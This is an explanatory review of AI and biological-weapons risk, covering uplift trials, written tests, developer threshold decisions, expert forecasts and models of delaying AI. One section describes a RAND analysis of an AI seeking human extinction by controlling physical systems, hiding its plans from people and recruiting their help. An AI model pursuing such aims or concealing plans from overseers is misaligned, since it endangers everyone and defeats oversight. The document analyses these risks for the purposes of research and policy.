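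The calculation leaves out that a superintelligence could also make the other actors less dangerous. If there were 30,000 capable biologists and a superintelligence halved each one's *P*, perhaps by helping to catch plotters, civilisation's median lifetime would increase as long as the superintelligence's own chance of ending civilisation stayed below 1.5 per cent a year. Sotos dismisses building a benevolent superintelligence for protection as "the pinnacle of hubris". He may be right that it is unrealistic, but he doesn't show that it would fail.

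### Amodei on ability and motive

Amodei is more worried about what AI might do for people who already want to kill. He had warned about AI and biological weapons for years (Fortune, 2026), and the essay gives his fullest explanation of the danger. Killing many people takes both ability and motive, and he thinks the two rarely go together. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers usually has none of these.

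There are exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", was a gifted mathematician who avoided capture for nearly 20 years, and the FBI blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on an army scientist. Amodei thinks such cases become famous because they are unusual. He fears that AI will make them more common by guiding an average person through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support helps a customer fix a computer.

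An example with invented figures shows how large the effect could be. In a country of 100 million adults, 10,000 have the skill to make a biological weapon. One in a million of these skilled people wants to kill on a vast scale, compared with one in 100,000 of everyone else. The expected number of people with both the skill and the wish is 0.01. If AI gave everyone the skill, that number would rise to about 1,000. If AI gave it to only one in a thousand of the unskilled people who want to kill, the number would still rise about a hundredfold, to about one.

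In Sotos's terms, AI would raise both *E* and the average *P*, because the people it made capable would be more likely to attack than those who already were. The argument doesn't depend entirely on skilled people being less murderous. If one in 100,000 of them also wanted to kill, the starting figure would be 0.1 instead of 0.01, and giving everyone the skill would still multiply it by 10,000.

Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against Amodei's view. He replies that if an attack is hard, nearly everyone who succeeds will be capable, even if most people who want to kill are not. That is reasonable, but it means that a list of successful attackers can't confirm his view. Confirming it would require information about people who wanted to attack but never managed to.

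The United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, according to Transformer, and biological attacks are extremely rare. This supports Amodei's claim that skilled people seldom want to commit them, but it is weak evidence of what unskilled people would do with the same ability. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, too few to show whether lack of knowledge is what stops people.

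Formal training may not be enough either. Seiichi Endo, a member of Aum Shinrikyo, tried to produce anthrax and Ebola. He had studied virology at Kyoto University and had both a motive and the backing of a rich organisation, but he failed. (Amodei mistakenly calls him the cult's leader, who was Shoko Asahara.) So even if an AI gave everyone a virologist's education, most people might still be unable to make a weapon, though Amodei thinks the work has become much easier since 1995.

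Most of the specialists Transformer interviewed worried more about skilled people, such as a disgruntled virologist, than about novices. If AI mainly helps people who already have the skill, it does not break the link between ability and motive. In the invented country, the expected number of capable people who want to kill would stay at 0.01, however much AI improved their chances of success.

### Whether people would use the ability

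Amodei himself thinks the best objection is that people who could use AI to make a biological weapon might not try. The work could take months, and most disturbed people don't have that much patience. The weapon might infect its maker, and it would be hard to aim at particular victims. It also doesn't fit the military fantasies of many violent people.

He adds that murderers tend to copy one another. Serial killing was more common in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in the following decades, without any new technology to explain the change. This suggests a method can be available long before many people choose it. It also means that one notorious biological attack could inspire others.

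Amodei considers this "very flimsy protection". Organised terrorists can be patient, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 were, and even if the motive is rare, one person or group with it is enough. He would bet against an immediate attack once the ability became widespread, but he sees a serious risk of a major one after millions of people have had it for a few years.

He expects such an attack might kill millions or more, though millions of deaths would be far below the threshold for civilisational devastation. His example of a worse threat is mirror bacteria, which a much more capable AI might help somebody create sooner than scientists expect. He says they could in the worst case destroy all life on Earth. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria in 2024 made a weaker claim.

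Amodei is probably much more worried about governments or other powerful organisations using AI to seize power than about small groups with weapons. He also takes seriously the possibility that AI systems will turn against people, but rejects the claim that this is inevitable.

### When AI itself uses the weapon

An AI system could also use a biological weapon for its own ends. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND Corporation, describes trying to work out whether this could cause human extinction. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started out doubting that AI could cause extinction by any means. They did not ask whether an AI would want to.

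They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone, even if AI launched all of the more than 12,000 in existence. They considered pathogens a plausible route, because someone could probably design a combination that killed nearly everyone infected. The main obstacle was that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them too. Ordinary global warming would leave habitable places near the poles, but industrial gases that trap much more heat than carbon dioxide might make even those places uninhabitable.

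Vermeer's team found that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to get people to help it and to hide its plans, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. They thought such an AI was plausible, and that someone might even create one by accident.

To cause extinction, an attacker would have to keep going after a collapse, and an AI might be better able to do this than humans. A terrorist group that released a successful plague would probably fall apart along with everyone else, and could not hunt for survivors on remote islands. An AI that could run its own power supply and machines might be able to. Hardly any of Sotos's 3,000 biologists could cause extinction, even if all of them could cause a collapse. A superintelligence might therefore be the first actor able to cause extinction.

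Vermeer and Sotos nevertheless recommend similar precautions. Vermeer favours fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on dangerous greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance, all of which would help whether the attacker was a person or a machine.

### One catastrophe with two causes

A plague that an AI releases is both an AI catastrophe and a biological one. The same is true of a plague that a terrorist could not have made without AI. Anyone comparing the threat from AI with the threat from weapons has to decide where to count the deaths from such a plague.

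Suppose that there are four ways civilisation could end this century, that only one of them can happen, and that their chances are as follows:

| What happens | Chance |
|---|---|
| People use a weapon of mass destruction and didn't need AI to do it | 2% |
| People use a weapon that they couldn't have made without AI | 3% |
| An AI uses a biological weapon for its own ends | 2% |
| An AI ends civilisation without such a weapon | 2% |

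The total is 9 per cent, but there are at least three ways to divide it:

| Basis for counting | Weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| What killed people | 7% | 2% |
| Who decided to do it | 5% | 4% |
| Whether it would have happened without AI | 2% | 7% |

Weapons are a much bigger threat than AI on the first basis and a slightly bigger one on the second. On the third, AI is the much bigger threat. Three people could agree on every probability in the first table and still give these three answers. If one of them published 7 per cent for weapons and another published 7 per cent for AI, a reader who added the two would get 14 per cent, which counts five points twice.

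Someone choosing what to do would learn more from how much each precaution would reduce the total. Preventing AI from helping attackers or attacking by itself would remove seven percentage points. A perfect defence against weapons of mass destruction would remove between five and seven, depending on whether an AI that couldn't use a plague would find another method. These reductions add up to more than the total of 9 per cent because removing either the AI or the weapon would prevent a catastrophe that needs both.

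It is often unclear whether published estimates count a plague released by AI as an AI risk or a biological one. In October 2025 Ajeya, a writer on the EA Forum, put existential risk at about 20 to 30 per cent from AI and 1 to 3 per cent from biology. If a tenth of the AI figure came from plagues released by AI, counting those as biological would more than double the biological figure. The AI figure would still be several times as large, so the ranking is fairly secure in this case. Ajeya nonetheless recommended that many people without a technical speciality move from AI safety to biosecurity, because fewer people work on biosecurity and it has more straightforward things to do.

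Metaculus forecasters have estimated how likely each cause would be to account for a global catastrophe if one occurred. At one point, their estimates added up to 132 per cent. Overlap between the causes may explain part of the excess, but it could also come from ordinary disagreement, because different people answered different questions.

Sotos's conclusion also depends on which catastrophes count as caused by AI. He calls superintelligence unimportant, but he thinks savant software poses the highest and most imminent existential risk of any software, and many people would call much of that software AI. If AI counts as the cause of every catastrophe that couldn't have happened without it, his argument implies that AI becomes a major threat long before superintelligence exists.

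## Whether AI has made biological weapons easier to build

By Sotos's argument, AI would be a major threat long before superintelligence, but only if it helps people make biological weapons. The usual measure of this help is *uplift*, which is how much more a person can accomplish with an AI system than with other tools. Those tools normally include the internet, since a chatbot that repeats what a search would have found adds very little.

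The evidence comes from written tests, trials with people, and developers' decisions about how dangerous their own models are. Written tests are easy to repeat with every new model, but they measure the quality of a model's answers, not what someone could do with them. A trial that gives AI to some people and withholds it from others directly measures how much AI helps. But a laboratory trial takes months, newer models come out before the results do, and participants don't make a real weapon. Developers can draw on both kinds of evidence, and on unpublished details that outsiders can't check. They often have to decide before they know how dangerous a model is, so a decision to add safeguards may mean only that they could not rule the danger out.

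### Written tests

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about problems that arise in laboratory work with viruses. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no false ones. A random guess would be right about one time in 16 on a question with four statements, and less often on a question with more. Expert virologists who could use the internet, but not AI or help from colleagues, averaged 22 per cent. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the leading model in 2025 outperformed 94 per cent of the virologists, even on questions in their own specialities.

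Scores have risen since. Anthropic reported 56 per cent for its Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November to describe a new model, Beam, compares 13 models on a similar test about human pathogens. Experts scored 31 per cent, and the weakest model scored 48 per cent. On the text-only questions of the virology test, Beam tied with a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that usually lets anyone download its models. Some high-scoring models are therefore ones whose makers cannot control who uses them.

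People who understand the subject write the questions in these tests and include the details that matter. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter or be able to tell good advice from bad.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices could get useful answers anyway. They gave 57 people difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent range 2.6 to 6.9). On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, the novices with AI outscored the experts. This comparison may favour the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question on the written tests. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted, despite the models' safeguards.

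The AI systems often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so some novices must have failed to ask for good answers or to recognise them. The novices therefore couldn't make use of some of the dangerous abilities that the tests measure, though that may change as people get used to working with AI.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which RAND asked 45 people, in groups, to plan a biological attack. Groups with AI and the internet did not produce significantly better plans than groups with the internet alone. The later study may have found a larger effect because models have improved a great deal since then, but the two studies also measured different things. RAND scored the plans, and a group can get several facts wrong and still write a plan that scores as well as the others.

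*ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents, which can use software and carry out a series of steps on their own. The leading agents matched or exceeded human experts on tasks that combine biology with programming. In one case, a model also wrote and ran instructions that a laboratory robot used to join pieces of DNA. This was one routine procedure in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped, but it suggests that a shortage of people with laboratory skills may matter less as laboratories become automated.

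### The trial in a real laboratory

The best evidence on how well novices can do hands-on laboratory work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no experience of the relevant laboratory work. All the participants could use the internet, and 77, chosen at random, could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. They spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. Their only training was in safety and how to use AI.

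Participants had five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus used in gene therapy. The study mainly measured how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

If two more people with AI had succeeded, that group would have been ahead. With so few successes, the results are consistent with AI cutting the chance of success to a quarter, multiplying it by 2.6, or anything in between. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish. They calculated afterwards that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

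Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. Other results also suggest that AI helped. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they learned about six days sooner how to keep human cells alive.

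The trial is strong evidence against a tenfold gain from the AI models of mid-2025. Skeptics of the danger can reasonably conclude that those models did not turn beginners into virologists, and that the fourfold gain on computer problems did not carry over to the laboratory. But the result is also compatible with fear of the danger, because the trial could easily have missed a doubling, and people who get further in eight weeks might finish in sixteen.

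A gain of 1.4 times at each of ten independent stages would multiply the chance of completing a project by almost 30. Gains did not seem to compound like this here. The same model estimated a gain of only 1.3 times for the three central tasks together, because AI did not help equally with all of them and people who are good at one task tend to be good at the others.

Five of the novices without AI, about one in 15, finished the central tasks with only the internet for help. Amodei fears that AI will give ability to people who have the motive to kill, and for that argument the number of capable people matters more than the ratio between the two groups. But the novices were given a laboratory, the materials and a safe virus, and they never had to join the tasks into one project. The trial shows that some of the skills are easier to pick up than one might think, but not that one undergraduate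 in 15 could make a weapon.

### Why most of the novices failed

Hong and colleagues thought the explanation was partly a lack of tacit knowledge, which a demonstration may convey better than text. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any AI model. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

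Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reached a different conclusion after going back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. They looked at assembling pieces of DNA, the one task in which the AI group had done slightly worse. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, only 29 went into the laboratory with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41 per cent) succeeded. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as having asked for the right materials, so having only 12 successes made practical skill look like the obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for both right and wrong materials, and then used the wrong ones.

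So about half of the 60 failed before their practical skill mattered, often after bad advice. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished. That estimate is probably too high, since people who recognised the right plan were likely more capable in other ways too. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so they expect a new trial could find more uplift.

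Rodriguez's co-authors come from RAND and from SecureBio, which helped to write the virology test. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. An organisation that exists to reduce biological dangers has some reason to stress them, but its count of what the participants used comes from the participants' own notebooks. The count does not contradict the history of failed weapons programmes, which had to grow, store and spread dangerous agents as well as make them, because the trial did not test growing, storing or spreading.

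Nobody appears to have published a similar trial with the models of 2026. The main evidence about how much these models can help novices comes from written tests, exercises on paper and the judgement of the companies that make them.

### What the developers have decided

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model helped people with biological weapons enough to require stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes the tests, which included trials of how well people could plan to acquire a weapon. In July 2025 OpenAI rated its ChatGPT agent "High" for biological and chemical danger, a level meant for systems that could meaningfully help novices create known threats. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this and applied the rating as a precaution.

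Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can replace the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold, though it said it was hard to be sure. It judged that the model had not reached the higher threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It expected that, without safeguards, the model could speed up well-resourced expert teams and materially improve their chances of developing a new weapon.

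The evidence that worried Anthropic most came from a defensive exercise. Six pairs, each a biologist and a skilled AI user, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from an imaginary engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant diseases. Two of the three pairs without a specialist beat every pair with one. Independent experts estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days to produce without AI.

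In another exercise, five teams used the model to plan a biological catastrophe. All of the plans turned out to have critical gaps, and the teams found the model least useful for obtaining and producing an agent. Other reviewers found that the model rarely came up with new ideas and often went ahead with a plan after detecting a flaw in it. Nobody tested whether any of its designs would work, so the exercises measured only how good the plans looked to experts.

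Anthropic made the same two judgements about Claude Opus 5 in July. In September it again found, "with some uncertainty", that its strongest model, now Claude Mythos 5.1, had reached the lower threshold but not the higher one.

The September finding may be consistent with the laboratory trial, in which AI made no significant difference to novices. Its models are about a year newer than the trial's, and a model can help a great deal with planning without getting anyone through the practical work. Anthropic's finding is strong evidence that the models give specific, useful information, but much weaker evidence about how many more people could now complete a weapon.

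Anthropic also has mixed incentives. An alarming result can make Anthropic look responsible and its product look powerful, but crossing a threshold brings costs and restrictions. MCNAIR, which published a review of Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, points out that the newest automated test for the higher threshold dated from May 2026. An old test may no longer distinguish a model just below the threshold from one just above it.

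### Who has tried to misuse it

In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had tried to use its models for work that could support biological weapons. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发*, all the people involved were researchers outside the United States, and Anthropic closed their accounts. One case concerned making bird flu spread more easily among mammals, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which cites a report in The Guardian. Legitimate laboratories do similar work to prepare for pandemics, so such a request does not prove that the researcher wanted a weapon.

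These people were trained, which fits many specialists' view that AI is more dangerous in the hands of people who are already skilled. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told The Guardian that in such cases AI amplifies expertise and does not remove the need for it. Police in India investigated a suspected plot in which a doctor and others allegedly used chatbots to look up a poison, but it is unclear whether the answers helped them.

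Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* acknowledges that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting its own biological weapons project. No novice is publicly known to have completed a biological weapon with AI, either. However, large biological attacks have always been rare, so a few years without one would be likely even if the risk had risen severalfold.

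### How experts changed their estimates

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate the increase. They asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with good forecasting records, how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then asked how the answer would change if AI reached various levels of ability. The table gives the specialists' median answers, as summarised by the Forecasting Research Institute.

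| Assumption | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards | 0.4% |

Most participants did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Someone who takes the table literally might therefore conclude that the risk is now 1.5 per cent a year, five times what the specialists had said.

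In the table, the risk is slightly higher if AI does well on a written test than if it enables half of all non-experts to make a live virus, though the second would be far more dangerous. The specialists probably assumed that an AI able to pass the test could do many other things too. That assumption became doubtful when AI passed so early, and the laboratory trial has since given further reason to doubt it.

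A later survey supports this reading. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, questioned 77 forecasters and specialists before Hong and colleagues published their trial. The median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3 per cent, even though AI had passed the virology test by the time of the survey. This survey also counted outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage. Participants expected 12 per cent of the novices to complete the central tasks without AI and 27 per cent with it. The virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated both figures the most.

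After they learned the real results, the median estimate of the risk fell to 0.2 per cent. By their own estimates, the median would rise to 0.7 per cent if a new trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without. They did not expect such a result soon, and guessed that 7 per cent would succeed with AI if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. These guesses may be too low, since many forecasters have underestimated AI's progress on written tests.

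Participants also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In the first round, a quarter of them put the risk at 0.005 per cent or less and a quarter put it at 1 per cent or more. That is at least a 200-fold difference, much larger than AI's effect on the median.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the risk with a model based on past cases and expert opinion. It assumes that AI raises the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points and also helps them plan an attack. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15 to 1 per cent, which adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. A summary of the report gives a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. The result depends heavily on the assumed ten-point increase. In the laboratory trial, the success rate was 1.4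 percentage points lower with AI than without it, though the statistical range extended to an increase of nearly 11 points.

All these estimates concern epidemics far smaller than a civilisational catastrophe. What Bostrom calls devastation would take about 12,000 times as many deaths as the threshold of 100,000. AI that helps people copy known viruses could make these smaller epidemics much more likely but add little to the chance of devastation, which would probably require something deadlier than any virus they could copy.

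### How much safeguards could help

In the table, AI raises the risk by 0.95 percentage points, and safeguards remove 0.85 points of that increase, or about nine tenths. With these safeguards, developers would keep their most capable models under their own control and make them resist attempts at misuse, and the law in major economies would require companies that make DNA to check their customers and orders.

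The world of 2026 only partly meets these conditions. Several companies protect their strongest models, but others release capable models that anyone can download and run privately, where the developer can't monitor their use. According to a report in Homeland Security Newswire's November round-up, the United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which specialists praised with reservations. Checks on orders have the advantage of applying regardless of which AI system, if any, the customer used.

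Safeguards can also hinder medical research. David Kainer, a computational biologist at the University of Queensland, told Australia's ABC, according to Lianhe Zaobao, that malicious and legitimate research often use very similar analysis, so strict filters may block useful work. Anthropic responds by giving vetted scientists access to abilities it withholds from the public. If the vetting works and nobody steals the model, this applies Bostrom's idea of letting protective technology advance ahead of dangerous technology.

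### AI that designs viruses

Chatbots mostly help people use existing knowledge. *Biological design tools*, which are specialised AI systems that propose new proteins or genes, might one day help somebody make a pathogen worse than any in nature. That possibility adds more to the risk of devastation than help with copying known viruses does.

In 2025 scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models called Evo to write whole genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The models had learned from a large collection of genomes, much as a chatbot learns from text. Sixteen of the designs became viruses that infected and killed *E. coli*. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes this as the first time generative AI had helped compose a complete, functional genome. Such viruses might eventually treat infections that antibiotics can't.

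The experiment shows that AI can produce a working genome, which requires many parts to fit together, but not that it can design a virus dangerous to people. Bacteriophages can't infect human cells, and the scientists started from one of the smallest and best understood of them. Most of their designs failed, but they could find the ones that worked because a laboratory can quickly test whether a virus kills bacteria. No comparable test exists for whether a new virus would spread from person to person and outpace the immune system. A designer would also have to improve several properties at once, and a change that helps one often harms another.

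General models are catching up with the specialised ones, however. In one test, 57 skilled people had attempted a design problem involving RNA, a molecule related to DNA. When Anthropic gave the problem to Mythos 5, one of the model's eight attempts produced a better design than any of theirs. Anthropic treats success on such tasks as necessary for designing dangerous organisms but far from sufficient. If the trend continues, the division between chatbots that explain and tools that design may not last. Design tools can also be fairly small, so rules aimed only at the largest AI systems might miss them.

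### AI in the hands of defenders

Defenders use the same AI abilities, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, to speed up the search for drugs and vaccines. The company Radical Numerics claims its model can recognise both natural and engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to a Wired article cited by Homeland Security Newswire. Such a tool could help in the first weeks of an outbreak. The British government has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up medical research and keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

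AI might still help attackers more at first, because it shortens planning and design, which may take attackers longer than defenders. In an invented example, an attack takes a year of planning and six months of practical work, while a vaccine takes a month to design and 11 months to test, make and deliver. If AI cuts planning and design time by three quarters, the attack takes nine months instead of 18, and the vaccine takes just over 11 months instead of 12. Defenders could avoid this disadvantage by doing more in advance, such as using AI to design vaccines against whole families of viruses and then testing them.

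AI could also help trace an attack to its source. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American advisory group, warns that AI might design biological agents that existing methods can't trace, but expects it to improve those methods too. Better tracing would mostly deter governments and organised groups that fear punishment. It would do little to prevent attacks by people who don't expect to survive, or accidental releases from laboratories.

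## Whether doing without AI would leave humanity exposed to its weapons

If AI helps attackers before it helps defenders, it may seem safest not to build more powerful AI. People who see AI as the way out of the danger reply that humanity would still have its weapons. They argue that biology would keep advancing, only more slowly, and that people would have to deal with the results without more powerful AI to help them.

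In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, Stephen McAleese argues that if synthetic biology one day let anyone cause an existential catastrophe, humanity might need universal surveillance or much better cooperation to prevent one. Humanity might not be competent enough to develop such technologies safely on its own. An *aligned* superintelligence, one that reliably pursues human aims, would probably improve humanity's chances. As Yudkowsky argued about nanotechnology, humanity would have fewer dangers to survive unaided if AI came first. *Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed* concludes that pausing AI research has risks of its own.

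That doesn't yet show that delay makes humanity less safe, because a delay also gives people time to make AI safer.

### What a year of delay is worth

McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He thought the chance might be 90 per cent if nobody had done any alignment research, which is work on making AI pursue human aims. Ord's estimate of 10 per cent assumes a lot of alignment research. McAleese also guessed that each year of research lowers the risk by one percentage point, so the problem would take about 50 years to solve. On these figures, delaying superintelligence lowers the total risk as long as each year of delay adds less than one percentage point of risk from other sources.

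On Ord's figures, asteroids, volcanoes, nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics together add about 0.003 percentage points of risk a year. McAleese thinks humanity could wait a thousand years if those were the only dangers besides AI. New technologies add much more. Ord puts the risk from engineered pandemics at one in 30 over a century, or about 0.03 points a year if spread evenly. Adding his figures for other and unforeseen man-made dangers brings the total to about 8 per cent over the century, or 0.08 points a year. Alexander's estimate of 50 per cent for a century without AI is about 0.7 points a year.

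The table shows how a year's delay affects the total risk if research gains one point a year, as McAleese guessed, and if it gains a tenth of a point.

| Other risk added by a year's delay | Research gains 1 point | Research gains 0.1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 points (Ord, engineered pandemics) | Falls by 0.97 | Falls by 0.07 |
| 0.08 points (Ord, with other and unforeseen dangers) | Falls by 0.92 | Falls by 0.02 |
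| 0.7 points (Alexander) | Falls by 0.3 | Rises by 0.6 |

McAleese says his guess only has to be right to within a factor of ten. That is accurate enough with Ord's figures, but with Alexander's, an error of that size would change the conclusion from waiting to hurrying.

Neither Ord's figure nor Alexander's is quite what the test requires. Ord's allows for the possibility that AI arrives first and removes the danger, so the risk would be higher in a world that waited to build AI. Alexander's includes stagnation and bad government as well as weapons, and he expected the trouble to come late. If the risk were only 0.1 points a year for the next fifty years, a research gain of 0.1 points would offset it, and there would be no reason to hurry until later.

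The rule also overstates how much waiting lowers the chance of survival. A weapons catastrophe affects whether humanity survives only if humanity would otherwise have survived AI. If AI has a 50 per cent chance of wiping out humanity, a 0.7 per cent chance of an earlier catastrophe lowers the chance of survival by only 0.35 percentage points. Research that adds 0.1 points a year to that chance still wouldn't justify waiting, but research that adds 0.4 would.

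### How long to wait

A reviewer of McAleese's project doubted that risk would fall in a straight line, since reducing it from 50 to 49 per cent is probably much easier than reducing it from 2 to 1. McAleese had expected a growing number of researchers to offset this difficulty, but he added a version in which the risk falls more slowly as it gets smaller.

In that version, waiting pays at first and later stops paying. If *p* is the chance that AI causes a catastrophe when somebody launches it, and *h* is the hazard rate from everything else, delay pays as long as *p* falls each year by more than

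*h* × (1 − *p*).

In other words, waiting is worthwhile as long as the proportional gain in safety exceeds the background hazard. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) has the same stopping rule. The table applies this rule with *p* starting at 50 per cent, assuming that a successful superintelligence ends all other danger.

| Other hazard | Research removes 2% of the remaining AI risk each year | Research removes 10% each year |
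|---|---|---|
| 0.03% a year | Wait about 170 years, launch at 1.6% risk | Wait about 50 years, launch at 0.3% |
| 0.1% a year | Wait about 120 years, launch at 5% | Wait about 40 years, launch at 1% |
| 0.7% a year | Wait about 33 years, launch at 26% | Wait about 20 years, launch at 6% |

Binder was surprised how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also worried that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk, so spreading safety techniques might not always make the world safer.

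The longest waits in the table shouldn't be taken literally. McAleese advises against waiting for centuries because he expects research to yield less each year and the chance of somebody inventing another dangerous technology, such as self-replicating machines, to grow.

Delaying AI also doesn't always make it safer. If computers keep getting cheaper during a pause, more groups will be able to build a superintelligence when it ends, including some that can't afford a safety team. McAleese calls this a *hardware overhang*. In the worst case, anyone could build a superintelligence on a home computer, and AI would pose the same problem as a cheap biological weapon.

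### Whether faster progress is safer

Economists have asked a similar question about technology in general. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a model in which the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. The total risk is then

∫ *δ*(*A*) / *Ȧ* d*A*,

where *A* is the level of technology, *δ*(*A*) is the hazard rate at that level, and *Ȧ* is the speed at which technology advances. The formula multiplies the hazard at each level by the time humanity spends there and adds up the results. If people go through a dangerous stretch twice as fast, they face half the risk from that stretch. The hazard rate may rise sooner, so people at the time may think that faster progress has made them less safe, although the total risk has fallen.

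A temporary burst of progress helps only if the hazard rate is already on course to fall towards zero fast enough. Otherwise catastrophe is certain either way, though a permanent speed-up can sometimes make the hazard rate fall fast enough to give humanity a chance of survival. Catastrophe is also certain in the long run if technology stops advancing while the hazard rate is above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that going back to the technology of 1924 would not avoid the danger, because people would largely have to live through the same nuclear standoffs again.

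They think wealth could make the hazard fall. As people get richer, they gain less from consuming more and stand to lose more in a catastrophe, so they become willing to give up more for safety. In their main example, the hazard rate is about 0.1 per cent a year today, begins to fall around 2050, and leaves humanity with a 65 per cent chance of long-term survival. Skipping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the inputs for illustration, so this isn't a forecast. If the value of extra consumption falls too slowly as people get richer, catastrophe is certain in the model even under the best policies.

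Faster progress can also make things worse. Suppose that technology gets more dangerous as it advances, but that safety measures improve at their own pace, so that the hazard rate is proportional to

*A* / (1 + *t*)²,

where *t* is the number of years from now. If *A* grows like the square root of time, the total risk is finite and humanity has some chance of escaping for good. If somebody speeds technology up so that *A* grows like *t* to the power of 1.5, while safety measures improve no faster, the total has no limit and catastrophe is certain.

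The model also gives a different answer if the danger comes from inventing a technology rather than living with it. A reader commenting on the earlier version of the model in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* pointed out that drawing balls from Bostrom's urn faster doesn't change the chance of a black one, but only brings the same risk sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that if each invention has a fixed risk, speed makes no difference unless it changes how much people spend on safety. If several inventions at once are more dangerous than the same ones in sequence, going faster can raise the total risk. Stopping would then be safest, provided that existing technology is safe.

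Existing technology, though not perfectly safe, might be much safer than what lies ahead. A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x-risk and growth* suggests that stagnation might be better if further progress would first take humanity through a period of much greater risk. To use invented figures, if the present hazard were 0.01 per cent a year and getting through that period carried a 50 per cent risk in total, humanity could stand still for about 7,000 years before it had run as much risk. In the 2025 revision of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner nevertheless conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

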